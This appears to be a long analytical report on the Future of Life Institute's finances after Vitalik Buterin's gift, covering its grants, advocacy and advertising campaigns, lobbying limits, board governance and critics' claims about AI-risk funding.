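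FLI's $1.5 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists for studying AI's effect on global risks paid for both research and policy work. The federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) lists informing policy among the project's aims. FLI recorded half of the grant in 2024.

Only one US grant in the table, $25,000 to Future Coalition, was explicitly for advocacy. But FLI had been funding other groups' messages for at least a year. In October 2023 it listed $500,000 for the Center for Humane Technology, which criticises the effects of social media and AI on people. FLI's *Center for Humane Technology* (2023) gives the purpose as policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk community", meaning that FLI wanted people who worry about existential risk to describe it in similar terms.

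### The grants of 2025

FLI has not published a full list of its 2025 grants. Its *2025 Grants* lists eight, described as "some of" its institutional grants, and FLI's pages for individual awards give the amounts for four of the eight.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| IASEAI | $1,950,000 | General support |
| Institute for Family Studies | $550,000 | A "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project |
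| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | $487,000 | Reporting on AI companies and governments |
| Faith Matters Foundation | $174,000 | Latter-day Saint discussion of AI |

The other four went to CARMA, which researches the risks of advanced AI and promotes its findings; the Foresight Institute, for hopeful visions of the future; the Talos Fellowship, which helps people start careers in European AI policy; and HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company, for online content about AI risk.

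Most of these recipients can reach people who would never read a paper on AI safety. The Institute for Family Studies publishes research on marriage and children, and FLI wrote on its grant page that this work "attracts attention and respect from across the ideological spectrum". FLI said it had no editorial control over the reporting funded by the journalism grant. But the aims stated in FLI's *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026) include influencing policy and regulation, so readers of those articles have reason to want to know who paid for them.

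FLI also ran an open competition in 2025 for groups that would organise the public. In *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, FLI said that many lawmakers already understood the risks of AI but felt no pressure to act because they did not think their voters cared. It offered up to $5 million, in grants of $100,000 to $500,000, and said it strongly preferred applicants who used professional organisers. It said it might fund large protests, among other projects, but was unlikely to support anything "overly partisan".

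Fourteen projects won funding. One mobilises trade unions in Germany and Greece against the misuse of AI. Others train students and workers to build local networks, help parents press legislators and companies for safeguards, map which Buddhist groups might take part in AI safety, and hold a summit for artists. One recipient works to stop superintelligence and to "normalize an international AI scaling moratorium". A project on military AI brings together people from the US, China and the EU, which is closer to diplomacy than to grassroots organising.

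Through its *Digital Media Accelerator*, FLI also pays online creators who already have a following and can explain problems such as losing control of AI. It awarded $250,000 to the *AI Narrative Project* (2026), which encourages storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media.

Most of the $26.7 million remains unexplained. The four grants with known amounts come to $3.2 million. If FLI paid out the full $5 million for public engagement in 2025 and the full $4 million it had offered for research on AI and the concentration of power, that would bring the total to $12.2 million. At least $14.6 million must then have gone to the four groups whose amounts are unknown or to recipients FLI has not listed. The unexplained amount is probably larger, since FLI initially pays only the first year of a multi-year award and can pay grants through donor-advised funds. FLI's tax return for 2025 should name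 the American recipients.

### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

FLI's best-known campaign cost it very little. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. FLI also called on governments to impose a pause if the companies refused. According to Longterm Wiki, more than 33,000 people signed, the letter received extensive media coverage, and no company paused. FLI has not published the letter's cost, but its entire marketing budget that year was under $1 million.

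In October 2025 a new FLI statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, reported that the statement had over 50,000 signatures.

The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. FLI published a poll alongside the statement to argue that Americans did not want superintelligence.

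Neither campaign achieved its stated aim. A year after the second one, FLI was complaining that companies were handing more and more of AI development to AI itself. The letters may have had a less direct effect, such as making it easier for a politician or a bishop to voice the same worry in public. The number of signatures is poor evidence of that, because most of the people who signed may have agreed beforehand.

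### New Orleans and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

In early January 2026, FLI convened about 90 people at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. They did not know who else would be there until they entered the room. According to AIChief (2026), which reposted an article from The Verge, the group included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists, strategists who had backed Bernie Sanders, and commentators from Trump's movement. The secrecy presumably made it easier to attend, because nobody had to justify the guest list to their own side beforehand.

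On 4 March, FLI announced the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a short document with five guidelines, including keeping humans in charge and making AI companies accountable. The organisations endorsing it include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Over 700 public figures signed it, according to *Strange Bedfellows* (2026). Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "this is the only issue" on which people as far apart as Bannon and Sanders were fighting for the same thing.

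At least two endorsers had received money from FLI: the Institute for Family Studies ($550,000) and the Center for Humane Technology ($500,000). The grants make the coalition look slightly less spontaneous, but that doesn't mean FLI bought their support, since it would naturally fund groups that already agreed with it. The large unions on the list needed no grant to take an interest, because their members were worried about their jobs.

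FLI tested the principles in a survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February. FLI's *New Poll* (2026) reports that respondents were shown pairs of opposing statements, and that 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI and 77% that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. It is hard to imagine a reasonable-sounding opposite to "Humanity must remain in control of AI", so it is perhaps surprising that 17% did not choose it. The survey gives little idea of how much voters care about the subject compared with, say, housing costs.

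Later in the year FLI held a one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which it says more than 650 leaders and advocates attended. FLI has not published the cost of the assembly or of the New Orleans meeting.

### Advertising in five states

The advertising began on 9 February 2026, between the New Orleans meeting and the declaration. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that Protect What's Human "could spend up to $8 million", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI planned to begin with a six- or seven-figure sum in each state. Several of these states were considering new AI laws.

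Journalists soon dropped the "up to" from the $8 million figure. Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, called the campaign an $8 million advertising blitz, and so did most later reports. North Carolina is the only state with a published figure. Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported $1.2 million there for television, streaming and online advertisements. If FLI spends the full $8 million, this campaign will have cost nearly as much as all its marketing from 2023 to 2025.

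One of the advertisements, "Hands", praises the people who built America with their hands and argues that a machine cannot take pride in a hard day's work or teach a son right from wrong. Hardin's announcement also quotes Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Neither the advertisement nor the announcement mentions extinction, the danger FLI's founders set out to prevent.

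The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Job losses and damage to human relationships come first. FLI can reach more people by talking about these concerns, and a law that makes AI companies test their products could help with several dangers at once. But FLI might also end up with laws about chatbots and children that do nothing to slow the development of superintelligence.

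FLI has had at least one concrete success on that narrower issue. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. It is not known whether the advertisements changed any votes in a state legislature. FLI could have gathered some evidence by comparing opinion before and after the advertisements, both in the five states and in similar states where it ran none, but it has not published such a comparison.

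After the midterm elections in November, FLI's head of US policy responded to the Senate results in *Statement* (Kleinman, 2026), under the headline "The pro-human movement is winning". Many things decide a Senate race, so a result that pleases FLI is weak evidence that its money helped to produce it.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

In November 2026 about 90 academics, authors, campaigners and technologists condemned the AI company Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. The statement also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

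FLI does not seem to have organised this one. The contact addresses belong to the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, is listed last. Three people from FLI signed: Tegmark, Aguirre and its chief government affairs officer, Jason Van Beek. Stephen Casper, one of the first Buterin fellows, also signed. Some signatories have little else in common with FLI, such as Guillaume Verdon, who is known online for arguing that AI should advance faster.

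FLI's own contribution was to publicise the statement, which it did on 18 November in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), quoting Tegmark and Aguirre at length. It also quoted the signatories as wanting to "curb Anthropic's political influence". Those words are not in the text on the statement's website, which refers instead to an "attempt to amass power", so FLI may have been working from an earlier draft.

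Aguirre wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI immediately and to push for laws that would bind its competitors. The main disagreement is over whether Anthropic should stop. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace in September. A company that wants a slower pace could stop alone and lose its influence over the others, or continue and add to the race it complains about. The signatories think Anthropic has used the second option as an excuse.

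### What a charity may spend on lobbying

FLI is a 501(c)(3) charity, named after the section of the US tax code that exempts it. Such charities may lobby as long as it isn't a "substantial part" of what they do. Because nobody knows exactly what "substantial" means, the law lets most public charities choose a fixed limit instead. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its mission, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of everything above that, up to a maximum of $1 million a year. A charity reaches the maximum when it spends $17 million:

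$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + 5% × $15.5 million = $1 million

FLI spent more than that in both 2024 and 2025, so its limit would be $1 million if it chose this test. The summary of its tax return does not show whether it did. A charity that goes over the limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that regularly exceeds it by half can lose its exemption. Charities under common control may have to share one limit, so FLI might not be able to double its limit by lobbying through a sister charity.

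FLI's known lobbying is well below $1 million. In 2024 it paid outside lobbyists $277,827 and listed $36,665 for lobbying in Europe, which may be part of the same sum. Congress Wiki, a website that compiles federal lobbying disclosures, lists a total of about $450,000 for FLI's filings through Dentons up to March 2026. Time FLI's own staff spend lobbying also counts towards the limit, and neither figure necessarily includes it. If lobbying made up the same share of professional fees in 2025 as in 2024, FLI paid outside lobbyists about $600,000 that year.

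An $8 million advertising campaign can comply with a $1 million lobbying limit because the law defines lobbying narrowly. Direct lobbying means expressing a view on specific legislation to legislators or to officials who help write laws. Grassroots lobbying means expressing such a view to the public and urging them to act on it, for example by calling their senator. An advertisement in favor of "commonsense" rules on AI that mentions no bill generally counts as public education, as do open letters, research reports and most polls. Grants to other charities usually don't count as lobbying unless the money is earmarked for it.

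The distinction matters for Protect What's Human because FLI can spend no more than $250,000 a year, a quarter of its total lobbying limit, on grassroots lobbying. If the North Carolina advertisements had named a bill in the state legislature and told viewers to contact their representatives about it, FLI would have spent nearly five times that allowance in one state. In the two weeks before a vote on a well-known bill, mass advertising can count as grassroots lobbying even if its message is vaguer.

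The rules on elections are stricter still, and a 501(c)(3) charity may not support or oppose any candidate at all. FLI launched the campaign in an election year. In the same announcement, it complained that technology companies were trying to elect their preferred candidates and promised to show where policymakers disagreed with their constituents. It can lawfully do that as long as it criticises positions and does not steer voters towards or away from a candidate. An advertisement that names a politician who is running becomes harder to defend the closer it appears to the election.

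Many charities deal with these limits by setting up a related 501(c)(4) organisation, which can lobby without limit and take some part in elections, though donors cannot deduct their gifts. FLI has a related nonprofit called Future of Life Action and Research, whose name suggests it may be one. FLI's accounts for 2025 do not give its tax status or describe its work. They show only that Aguirre is on its board and that it owed FLI $2,883 at the end of the year for payroll and other shared costs, which suggests it had barely started.

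### The money on the other side

FLI presents its Protect What's Human campaign as an answer to political groups funded by the technology industry, some of which are much bigger. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. That is more than 12 times the maximum FLI said it might spend on the campaign, and more than twice FLI's total spending in 2025. Meta has also set up its own political groups.

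But the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours safeguards on AI. On many bills, Anthropic and FLI would be funding the same side. That may be why the MisAnthropic signatories object so strongly to what they call Anthropic's "self-serving regulation".

Lightcone, FLI and FLF had about $204 million in reserves between them at their last known balances, roughly twice what Leading the Future started with. But Leading the Future is a super PAC, a type of political committee that can raise unlimited sums and, unlike the three charities, spend them on telling people whom to vote for, provided it does not coordinate with the candidates.

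## 2023 to 2026: disclosure of the gift and criticism of its influence

FLI announced Buterin's gift in July 2021 but not the amount. Most people who follow AI policy learned the amount when Politico reported it in March 2024. By then, FLI had been central to the debate over AI laws for a year because of its open letter calling for a pause. Critics asked whether one donor's money was shaping those laws.

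### How the size of the gift became public

Most of this information was available sooner in FLI's tax return for 2021, which was due by November 2022 at the latest and lists $665.9 million in noncash gifts. The public copy of a public charity's return omits donors' names, so a reader would have had to connect the figure to Buterin through FLI's newsletters or the blockchain record of his transfers.

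Nonprofits on the EU's transparency register, a public list of organisations that try to influence EU policy, state their budget and name their main contributors. In 2023, FLI's entry put Buterin's gift at €603 million. This implies a rate of about $1.10 to the euro, close to the exchange rate in 2023. At the May 2021 rate of about $1.21, the gift would have been worth roughly €550 million, so FLI probably converted the dollar figure when it filled in the form.

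| Date | Document | What FLI disclosed about the gift |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Newsletter | A $25 million grant programme credited to Buterin, no total |
| Due by November 2022 | Form 990 for 2021 | $665.9 million in noncash gifts, no donor named |
| 2023 | EU transparency register | €603 million |
| July 2023 | German lobby register | No amount, but a reference to the EU entry |
| October 2023 | Annual report for 2022 | A "large and unconditional donation" from Buterin, no amount |

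In its July 2023 entry in the German parliament's lobby register, FLI declined to supply its 2022 accounts because their audit was unfinished. It referred readers to its finances page and the EU register. FLI was therefore not hiding the figure, though few people would have checked those sources.

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) annual report for 2022 is harder to defend. FLI reported spending $4.4 million on "FLI activities" that year and described a selection of five grants totalling $3.7 million. According to its accounts, it made $372.7 million in grants, about a hundred times the total for those five. FLI may have left the large transfers out of its spending figure because it did not count them as "activities". But a reader would have thought that FLI was spending a few million dollars a year from an endowment of unknown size, and would not have learned that nearly all of that endowment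 had just moved to other organisations. FLI also gave its income for the year as about $10,000, although it had earned $4.4 million in dividends and interest.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had no legal duty to publicise the gift. Charities often do not publicise large donations, either to protect the donor's privacy or to avoid attracting many requests. Privacy was an unlikely reason here, since FLI had already named Buterin as the donor and put his name on its fellowships. In November 2026, FLI's finances page called the gift "widely-reported" but still did not give its size.

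### Whether the money favours distant risks or large companies

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, was one of the critics of FLI's influence. Critics worry that so much money from one person could tilt regulation towards speculative risks, or in favour of the largest AI companies. If lawmakers hear mostly about extinction, they may neglect the harm AI is already doing. If they require licences or expensive safety tests, Google can pay for them more easily than a start-up or a group of volunteers who give their models away.

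Similar complaints predate the Politico report. Margaret Mitchell, another AI researcher and co-author of a paper cited in FLI's pause letter, objected that the letter set priorities that suited FLI's supporters and ignored people whom AI was already hurting. Kayser-Bril (2026) has since made a more cynical version of the argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, which compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and agreed to call for more research. In his view, AI companies fend off regulation by talking constantly about future dangers.

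That is a poor description of FLI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act, though it may describe some companies. FLI affected the AI Act more clearly than any other law. In August 2021, it sent the European Commission recommendations on general-purpose AI, meaning systems like GPT-3 that people can use for many tasks. Slovenia, which then held the EU presidency, proposed to exempt these systems. FLI kept arguing against the exemption, and in May 2022, under the French presidency, a new draft put requirements on their developers. The European Parliament approved a version with such requirements in June 2023.

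FLI opposed the exemption, which would have benefited the companies that build the largest models. The critics have a point about small developers of general-purpose models, which could also have benefited from an exemption. But FLI spent two years trying to bring the big AI companies' main product under the law, which a lobbyist for those companies would not have done.

FLI calls its role in this "instrumental", but other groups were pressing for the same change, so its share of the credit is uncertain. It does seem to have achieved a lot with little money. Based on the percentages in its annual report for 2022, FLI spent about $440,000 on staff for advocacy in the EU and $220,000 on staff for advocacy in the US. The total was only about a thousandth of Buterin's gift, but it was more than the whole organisation had spent in 2020. FLI could not have paid for this work from its old income,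 so the gift did buy influence.

There is better evidence that FLI directs attention towards distant risks. When the US standards agency NIST was writing its guidance on managing AI risk, FLI stressed the urgency of extreme risks. FLI also pays for other groups to take part in the debate. It gave The Future Society, a policy group, €365,000 in 2023, 18% of the group's budget, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*. The group disclosed the funding, but a policymaker in Brussels who heard from both organisations might not have known about it.

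FLI's emphasis has changed since then. It now writes in its FAQ that AI is "destroying lives today", citing addiction, psychological harm and lost jobs, and its 2026 advertisements took the same approach. FLI's central demand is still a halt to superintelligence, so a critic could call this a change of marketing. But the laws it now asks for, such as safety tests for chatbots that children use, would address harms that its critics accused it of ignoring.

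FLI responds to criticism of its influence by pointing out that the technology industry spends far more. This is true of elections, where FLI cannot back candidates. Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, raised $25 million in the first three months of 2026 and had about $51 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). All $25 million came from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders.

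FLI and its affiliates, however, had about four times Leading the Future's cash reserves at last count. The size of the industry's budget shows that the objection to one person having so much influence applies to others too, but it does not answer that objection. On the side that favours regulation, Anthropic was Public First Action's only disclosed donor in February 2026, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

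FLI also replies that it takes no money from AI companies, and names Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI" as companies it would refuse. Musk paid for FLI's first research programme in 2015, years before he founded an AI company of his own. The ban on donations does not stop FLI's directors from owning shares in an AI company or working for one.

### Whom the board answers to

Most charities have to satisfy members, who can vote out a committee, or donors, who can stop giving. FLI has no voting members, and its donors other than Lightcone give so little that losing them all would barely affect it. The tax authority and state attorneys general can act if FLI breaks the law, but they have no say in whether it spends its money wisely, which is left to its five directors.

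FLI argues that this is an advantage, because an endowment "helps guarantee the independence necessary to pursue our mission without compromise". The funding of other AI safety groups lends this some support. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of donations depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. A group hoping for some of that money has a reason to want the sales to go well. In November 2026, FLI publicised a statement condemning Anthropic while the company was preparing its sale, without having to worry about losing a donor.

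FLI adds that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. The evidence supports this. He gave the money without conditions, and in March 2026 he publicly criticised FLI's direction, which would be odd if he could have changed it from the inside. But if the largest donor has no influence and the small donors do not matter, then nobody outside the board has much influence, which strengthens the concern about the board.

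Two of FLI's board members, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark, are married, and a third, Aguirre, is also the executive director. FLI paid all three in 2022, so a majority of the board earned money from the organisation it oversaw. A charity's Form 990 has to list what it pays each director, but FLI's finances page gives only one total for all staff.

US charities may legally pay directors and appoint married couples to their boards, but this arrangement falls short of common advice. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, which assesses American charities, recommends that a board of this size have no more than one paid member. Paid directors who also manage the charity find it harder to vote against management.

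FLI's board has adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, which is linked from its finances page. Under a typical policy, a director with a personal interest in a decision must declare it and leave while the others vote. Such a rule could be difficult to apply to grants for Improve the News, the news project Tegmark founded. FLI and Lightcone gave it $14.2 million between 2021 and 2024, well above the highest estimate for the cost of all 19 Buterin fellowships. If Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark both left the room, three of FLI's five directors could still vote. Lightcone had only four directors in 2022, and if its board has not changed, the same recusals would leave only Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn. Aguirre runs FLI alongside Tegmark, so Tallinn would be the only voting director without a job at stake.

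The project may well deserve the money, and the grants are not evidence that Tegmark gained from them personally. But outsiders cannot tell whether anyone scrutinized the project before FLI funded it. FLI could resolve much of this doubt by publishing which directors recused themselves from which grants.

Tallinn has a different kind of conflict. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The article also describes him as an observer on the company's board. Buterin gave away his SHIB in May 2021 too. If Tallinn has kept his shares, he could gain a great deal from Anthropic's sale, and he could gain even more if a law slowed Anthropic's competitors more than it slowed Anthropic.

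In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said that donors did not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". By November, it had replaced this with a statement that Tallinn takes part as one of five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others, and that no other donor has influence. The new statement is more informative, but it still does not mention his investment in Anthropic, which matters more than his past donations to FLI.

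Viktoriya Krakovna, who was on the board in 2022, worked at DeepMind. The current requirement that Buterin fellows who join that company give away half their salary seems hard to justify if a director could work there freely.

FLI's behaviour does not suggest that either connection has softened its views. It has gone from asking for a six-month pause to demanding a ban on superintelligence, and it accused Anthropic of recklessness just before a sale that could benefit one of its directors. Tallinn was not among the three people from FLI who signed the statement against Anthropic. He may have chosen not to sign because of his shares or because he disagreed with it.

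### The offer to Nya Dagbladet's foundation

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo, which investigates the far right, reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark replied that FLI had learned about the newspaper's views only through checks a few months after making the offer, and had then immediately withdrawn it.

If this account is right, FLI did not knowingly support the far right, and its checks caught the problem before it paid any money. But it investigated only after making the offer. An hour on the newspaper's website should have been enough to raise concerns, and Tegmark, who grew up in Sweden, could read it. The press linked FLI to an extremist publication because of a grant it never paid.

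The timing supports the critics who thought FLI had taken on too much too quickly. FLI had described itself as largely volunteer-run until 2021. Its annual report for 2022 lists 19 staff, and only one, a grants manager, had a job title that mentioned grants. That year the team was also hiring, reorganising FLI, running two contests for writers, opening its call for research on nuclear war and moving most of the endowment to new organisations.

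A single withdrawn offer is weak evidence about FLI's other grants. FLI has outside experts review proposals for its research competitions, and it sends some of its other grants through larger charities that do their own checks. But the pressure on its staff has grown. Excluding the transfer to Lightcone, its grants grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025, while its payroll about doubled. Its grants rose from about one dollar for every dollar spent on staff in 2023 to more than five in 2025.

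The case also supports FLI's early caution, because spending Buterin's money faster would have meant many more decisions like the one FLI got wrong here.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went much further than FLI's earlier critics, arguing that Americans distrust AI because a network of billionaires has paid to frighten them. He called it the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and put its cost at $1 billion, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

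Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches how people talk about technology and published a map of the field's funding in October 2026. She had already counted hundreds of groups that want strict rules on advanced AI or a halt to it, and traced much of their money to four donors: Buterin, Tallinn, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She concluded that the movement was "top down", not grassroots.

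Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors supply a large share of the money. FLI is an extreme example, since one person gave nearly all the money it has spent since 2021. FLI says it is not affiliated with effective altruism, the movement Sacks blames, but Buterin considered himself part of that movement when he made the gift.

Sacks's further claim that the money created the public's distrust is much weaker. His main evidence was that 83% of people in China think AI does more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 gives the same figures, along with 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. If American campaigners had caused the gap with China, people in countries where they spend much less should be more optimistic than Americans, but Canadians and the Dutch are only about as optimistic.

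The subjects people worry about don't fit Sacks's theory either. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the public is concerned about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the billionaires talk about extinction. This was a good reply in 2025, but it is less useful now that FLI runs television advertisements about jobs and children, because a future poll showing more concern about those subjects would fit Sacks's theory as well as Adelstein's.

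FLI's budget up to that point also seems too small for the effect Sacks describes. It spent about $8.7 million on marketing between 2023 and 2025. If all of it had gone on reaching Americans, it would have come to about two and a half cents per person over three years. Other organisations had budgets too, and free publicity can spread a message a long way, as it did with FLI's pause letter. Still, people also form opinions about AI by using it and by hearing its makers predict that it will take their jobs.

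Open Philanthropy, the largest funder on Weiss-Blatt's list, replied that it wants to realise AI's benefits and supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognise. Adelstein answered that rich people believing in a danger is no argument against it, which is true, but their money is not evidence for the danger either.

### How to count a billion dollars

The total of "over $1 billion" depends heavily on FLI. In a post on X preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt noted that two earlier totals for spending on existential risk from AI, $500 million and $883 million, left out FLI's $665 million. She added it and got new totals of about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

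But FLI sold the tokens for less than that, and it had not spent most of the proceeds. The table shows how much the answer changes with the figure used for FLI.

| Figure used for FLI | Added to $500 million | Added to $883 million |
|---|---|---|
| Booked value of the gift, $665.8 million | $1.17 billion | $1.55 billion |
| Estimated proceeds, $420 million to $540 million | $0.92 billion to $1.04 billion | $1.30 billion to $1.42 billion |
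| Spending from 2021 to 2025 without the large transfers, about $100 million | $0.60 billion | $0.98 billion |

The first two rows show how much money the movement controls, and the last is closer to how much it has spent on influence. If Sacks wants to argue that money has changed public opinion, the last row is the relevant one, because unspent money hasn't been used to persuade anyone. The true figure could be higher if the $180.9 million that FLI gave to an unlisted recipient in 2022 has since paid for campaigns.

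Anyone who adds up grants from tax returns faces another problem. Suppose Buterin gives FLI a dollar, FLI passes it to Lightcone, Lightcone gives it back, and FLI grants it to a university. Four grants of a dollar appear in the records, although the university has only one dollar to spend. The real transfers could produce a very large phantom total:

| Transfer | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buterin to FLI, at booked value | 665.8 |
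| FLI to Lightcone, 2022 and 2023 | 169.1 |
| FLI to FLF, 2022 | 25.0 |
| FLI to an unlisted recipient, 2022 | 180.9 |
| FLI and Lightcone to Silicon Valley Community Foundation, 2021 to 2024 | 30.8 |
| Lightcone to FLI, 2023 to 2025 | 70.5 |
| Total | 1,142.1 |

A careless researcher would therefore count more than $1.1 billion from a gift that raised about half that at most. Weiss-Blatt did not make this mistake with FLI in her post, since she added the gift only once. To avoid it, a researcher has to count money only when it leaves the original donor or only when it reaches the group that finally uses it. The same mistake is possible in totals for the other side. Leading the Future passed $13 million to affiliated groups in early 2026, so adding their income to its own counts that money twice.

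Some published totals differ so much that they cannot be measuring the same thing. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, put the spending of a "tight network of donors" at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged, according to a New York Post article quoted by Pixel Envy. The $5.9 billion is about six times Sacks's figure and includes $611 million in political donations, nearly all for Democrats. The donors also give to causes such as global health. The same article quotes the head of Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future that does not have to disclose its donors, who accuses the "doomers" of not caring if America falls behind.

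### FLI beside other funders

The Bull Moose Project puts Coefficient Giving at the centre of the network. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the grant-maker that Moskovitz funds and that Weiss-Blatt called "by far" the largest donor in the field. FLI was once one of its smaller grantees. It received $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy in total, according to the online Effective Altruism Forum. Buterin's gift, at its booked value, was 350 times as much.

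The gift made FLI one of the richest organisations concerned with AI risk, but not one of the largest funders. Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan. That grant is larger than all of FLI's 2025 grants combined, and 72 times the $500,000 FLI listed for Redwood in 2023. A researcher seeking funding would usually do better to apply to Coefficient Giving.

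FLI stands out more as a campaigner. It demands a halt to superintelligence, while Open Philanthropy has also funded technical research at AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Groups that want to organise protests against those companies, or persuade churches to oppose them, have fewer potential funders, so FLI's $5 million programme for public engagement could help them substantially. Buterin's money therefore probably influences this part of the movement more than AI safety research.

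FLI may soon be much smaller relative to the other funders. Stan estimates that the two AI companies' share sales could lead to $40 billion a year in donations. Much of that money may never be donated or may go to other causes, but at that rate donors would give an amount equal to the $204 million in known reserves from Buterin's gift in about two days.

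## March 2026: Buterin distances himself from the institute

On 13 March 2026, a month after FLI began advertising in five states, Buterin published a long post on X about his gift. He wrote that people often connected him to FLI's policy work because of the donation, and that he wanted to explain his connection to FLI and where they differed. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* summarises his view that giving the money did not make him responsible for FLI's policies. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026) reports that he had already told FLI about his disagreements several times.

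Buterin says FLI showed him "a comprehensive roadmap" in 2021 that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks. It also covered promoting peace and what he calls "pro-epistemics", helping people find out what is true when others are trying to mislead them. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes this passage at length. Buterin thinks FLI has since turned to cultural and political action on AI, which he had not agreed to support.

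Buterin expected FLI to raise at most $25 million from his gift. Spread over five years, that would have been $5 million a year, less than FLI's 2025 marketing budget and too little to pay for the campaigns he now objects to.

### Campaigns that backfire

Buterin's case against FLI's political work has three steps:

1. FLI now puts much of its effort into changing culture and law.
2. Large, coordinated political campaigns with a lot of money behind them easily have results that nobody intended. They provoke a backlash, or they produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile".
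3. FLI could therefore make the world less safe while meaning well.

The second step is hard to test. A backlash has come from both the AI industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, and David Sacks. But Leading the Future began six months before FLI's advertisements, and its backers would have had commercial reasons to oppose strict AI laws even if FLI had never existed.

Buterin has a better argument about the laws themselves. According to MEXC, he pointed out that rules on dangerous technology often exempt national security organisations, which he considers one of the more likely sources of danger. His example was pandemic leaks from government laboratories. The EU's AI Act, the law that FLI influenced most clearly, does exempt AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. FLI probably could not have prevented that, because governments decide what goes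 into the law. Still, having no law at all would leave the army just as free and would not restrict companies either.

### Safeguards that people can get around

His other argument concerns biology. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, and makers of laboratory machines that print DNA can build in the same check. AI companies train their models to refuse to help with such requests. Buterin reasons as follows:

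1. FLI's main approach to biosafety is to make AI models and DNA machines refuse dangerous requests.
2. People can get around a refusal. They can "jailbreak" a model, which means tricking it with a cleverly worded request, or they can fine-tune it, which means training it further until it no longer refuses.
3. Anyone who relies entirely on refusals will end up wanting to ban open-source AI, because nobody can stop people from altering a model they have downloaded.
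4. The next step is to help one "good-guy AI company" dominate the world and keep everyone else from catching up.
5. That makes the rest of the world an enemy, so the strategy backfires.

He is right about jailbreaking and fine-tuning, but a barrier that stops most people is still useful unless those who get past it publish instructions for the rest. Tricks for getting around a chatbot's refusals spread online within days, but someone who gets a dangerous order past a DNA company still has to turn the material into a working virus. The argument is therefore stronger against refusals in software than against checks on DNA orders.

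The later steps do not describe FLI well. FLI gave the Center for AI Safety an award to run a competition for safeguards that people cannot remove from downloadable models. If the competition succeeds, the case for banning such models gets weaker. FLI also wants to stop every company from building superintelligence, rather than have one good company win. That includes Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

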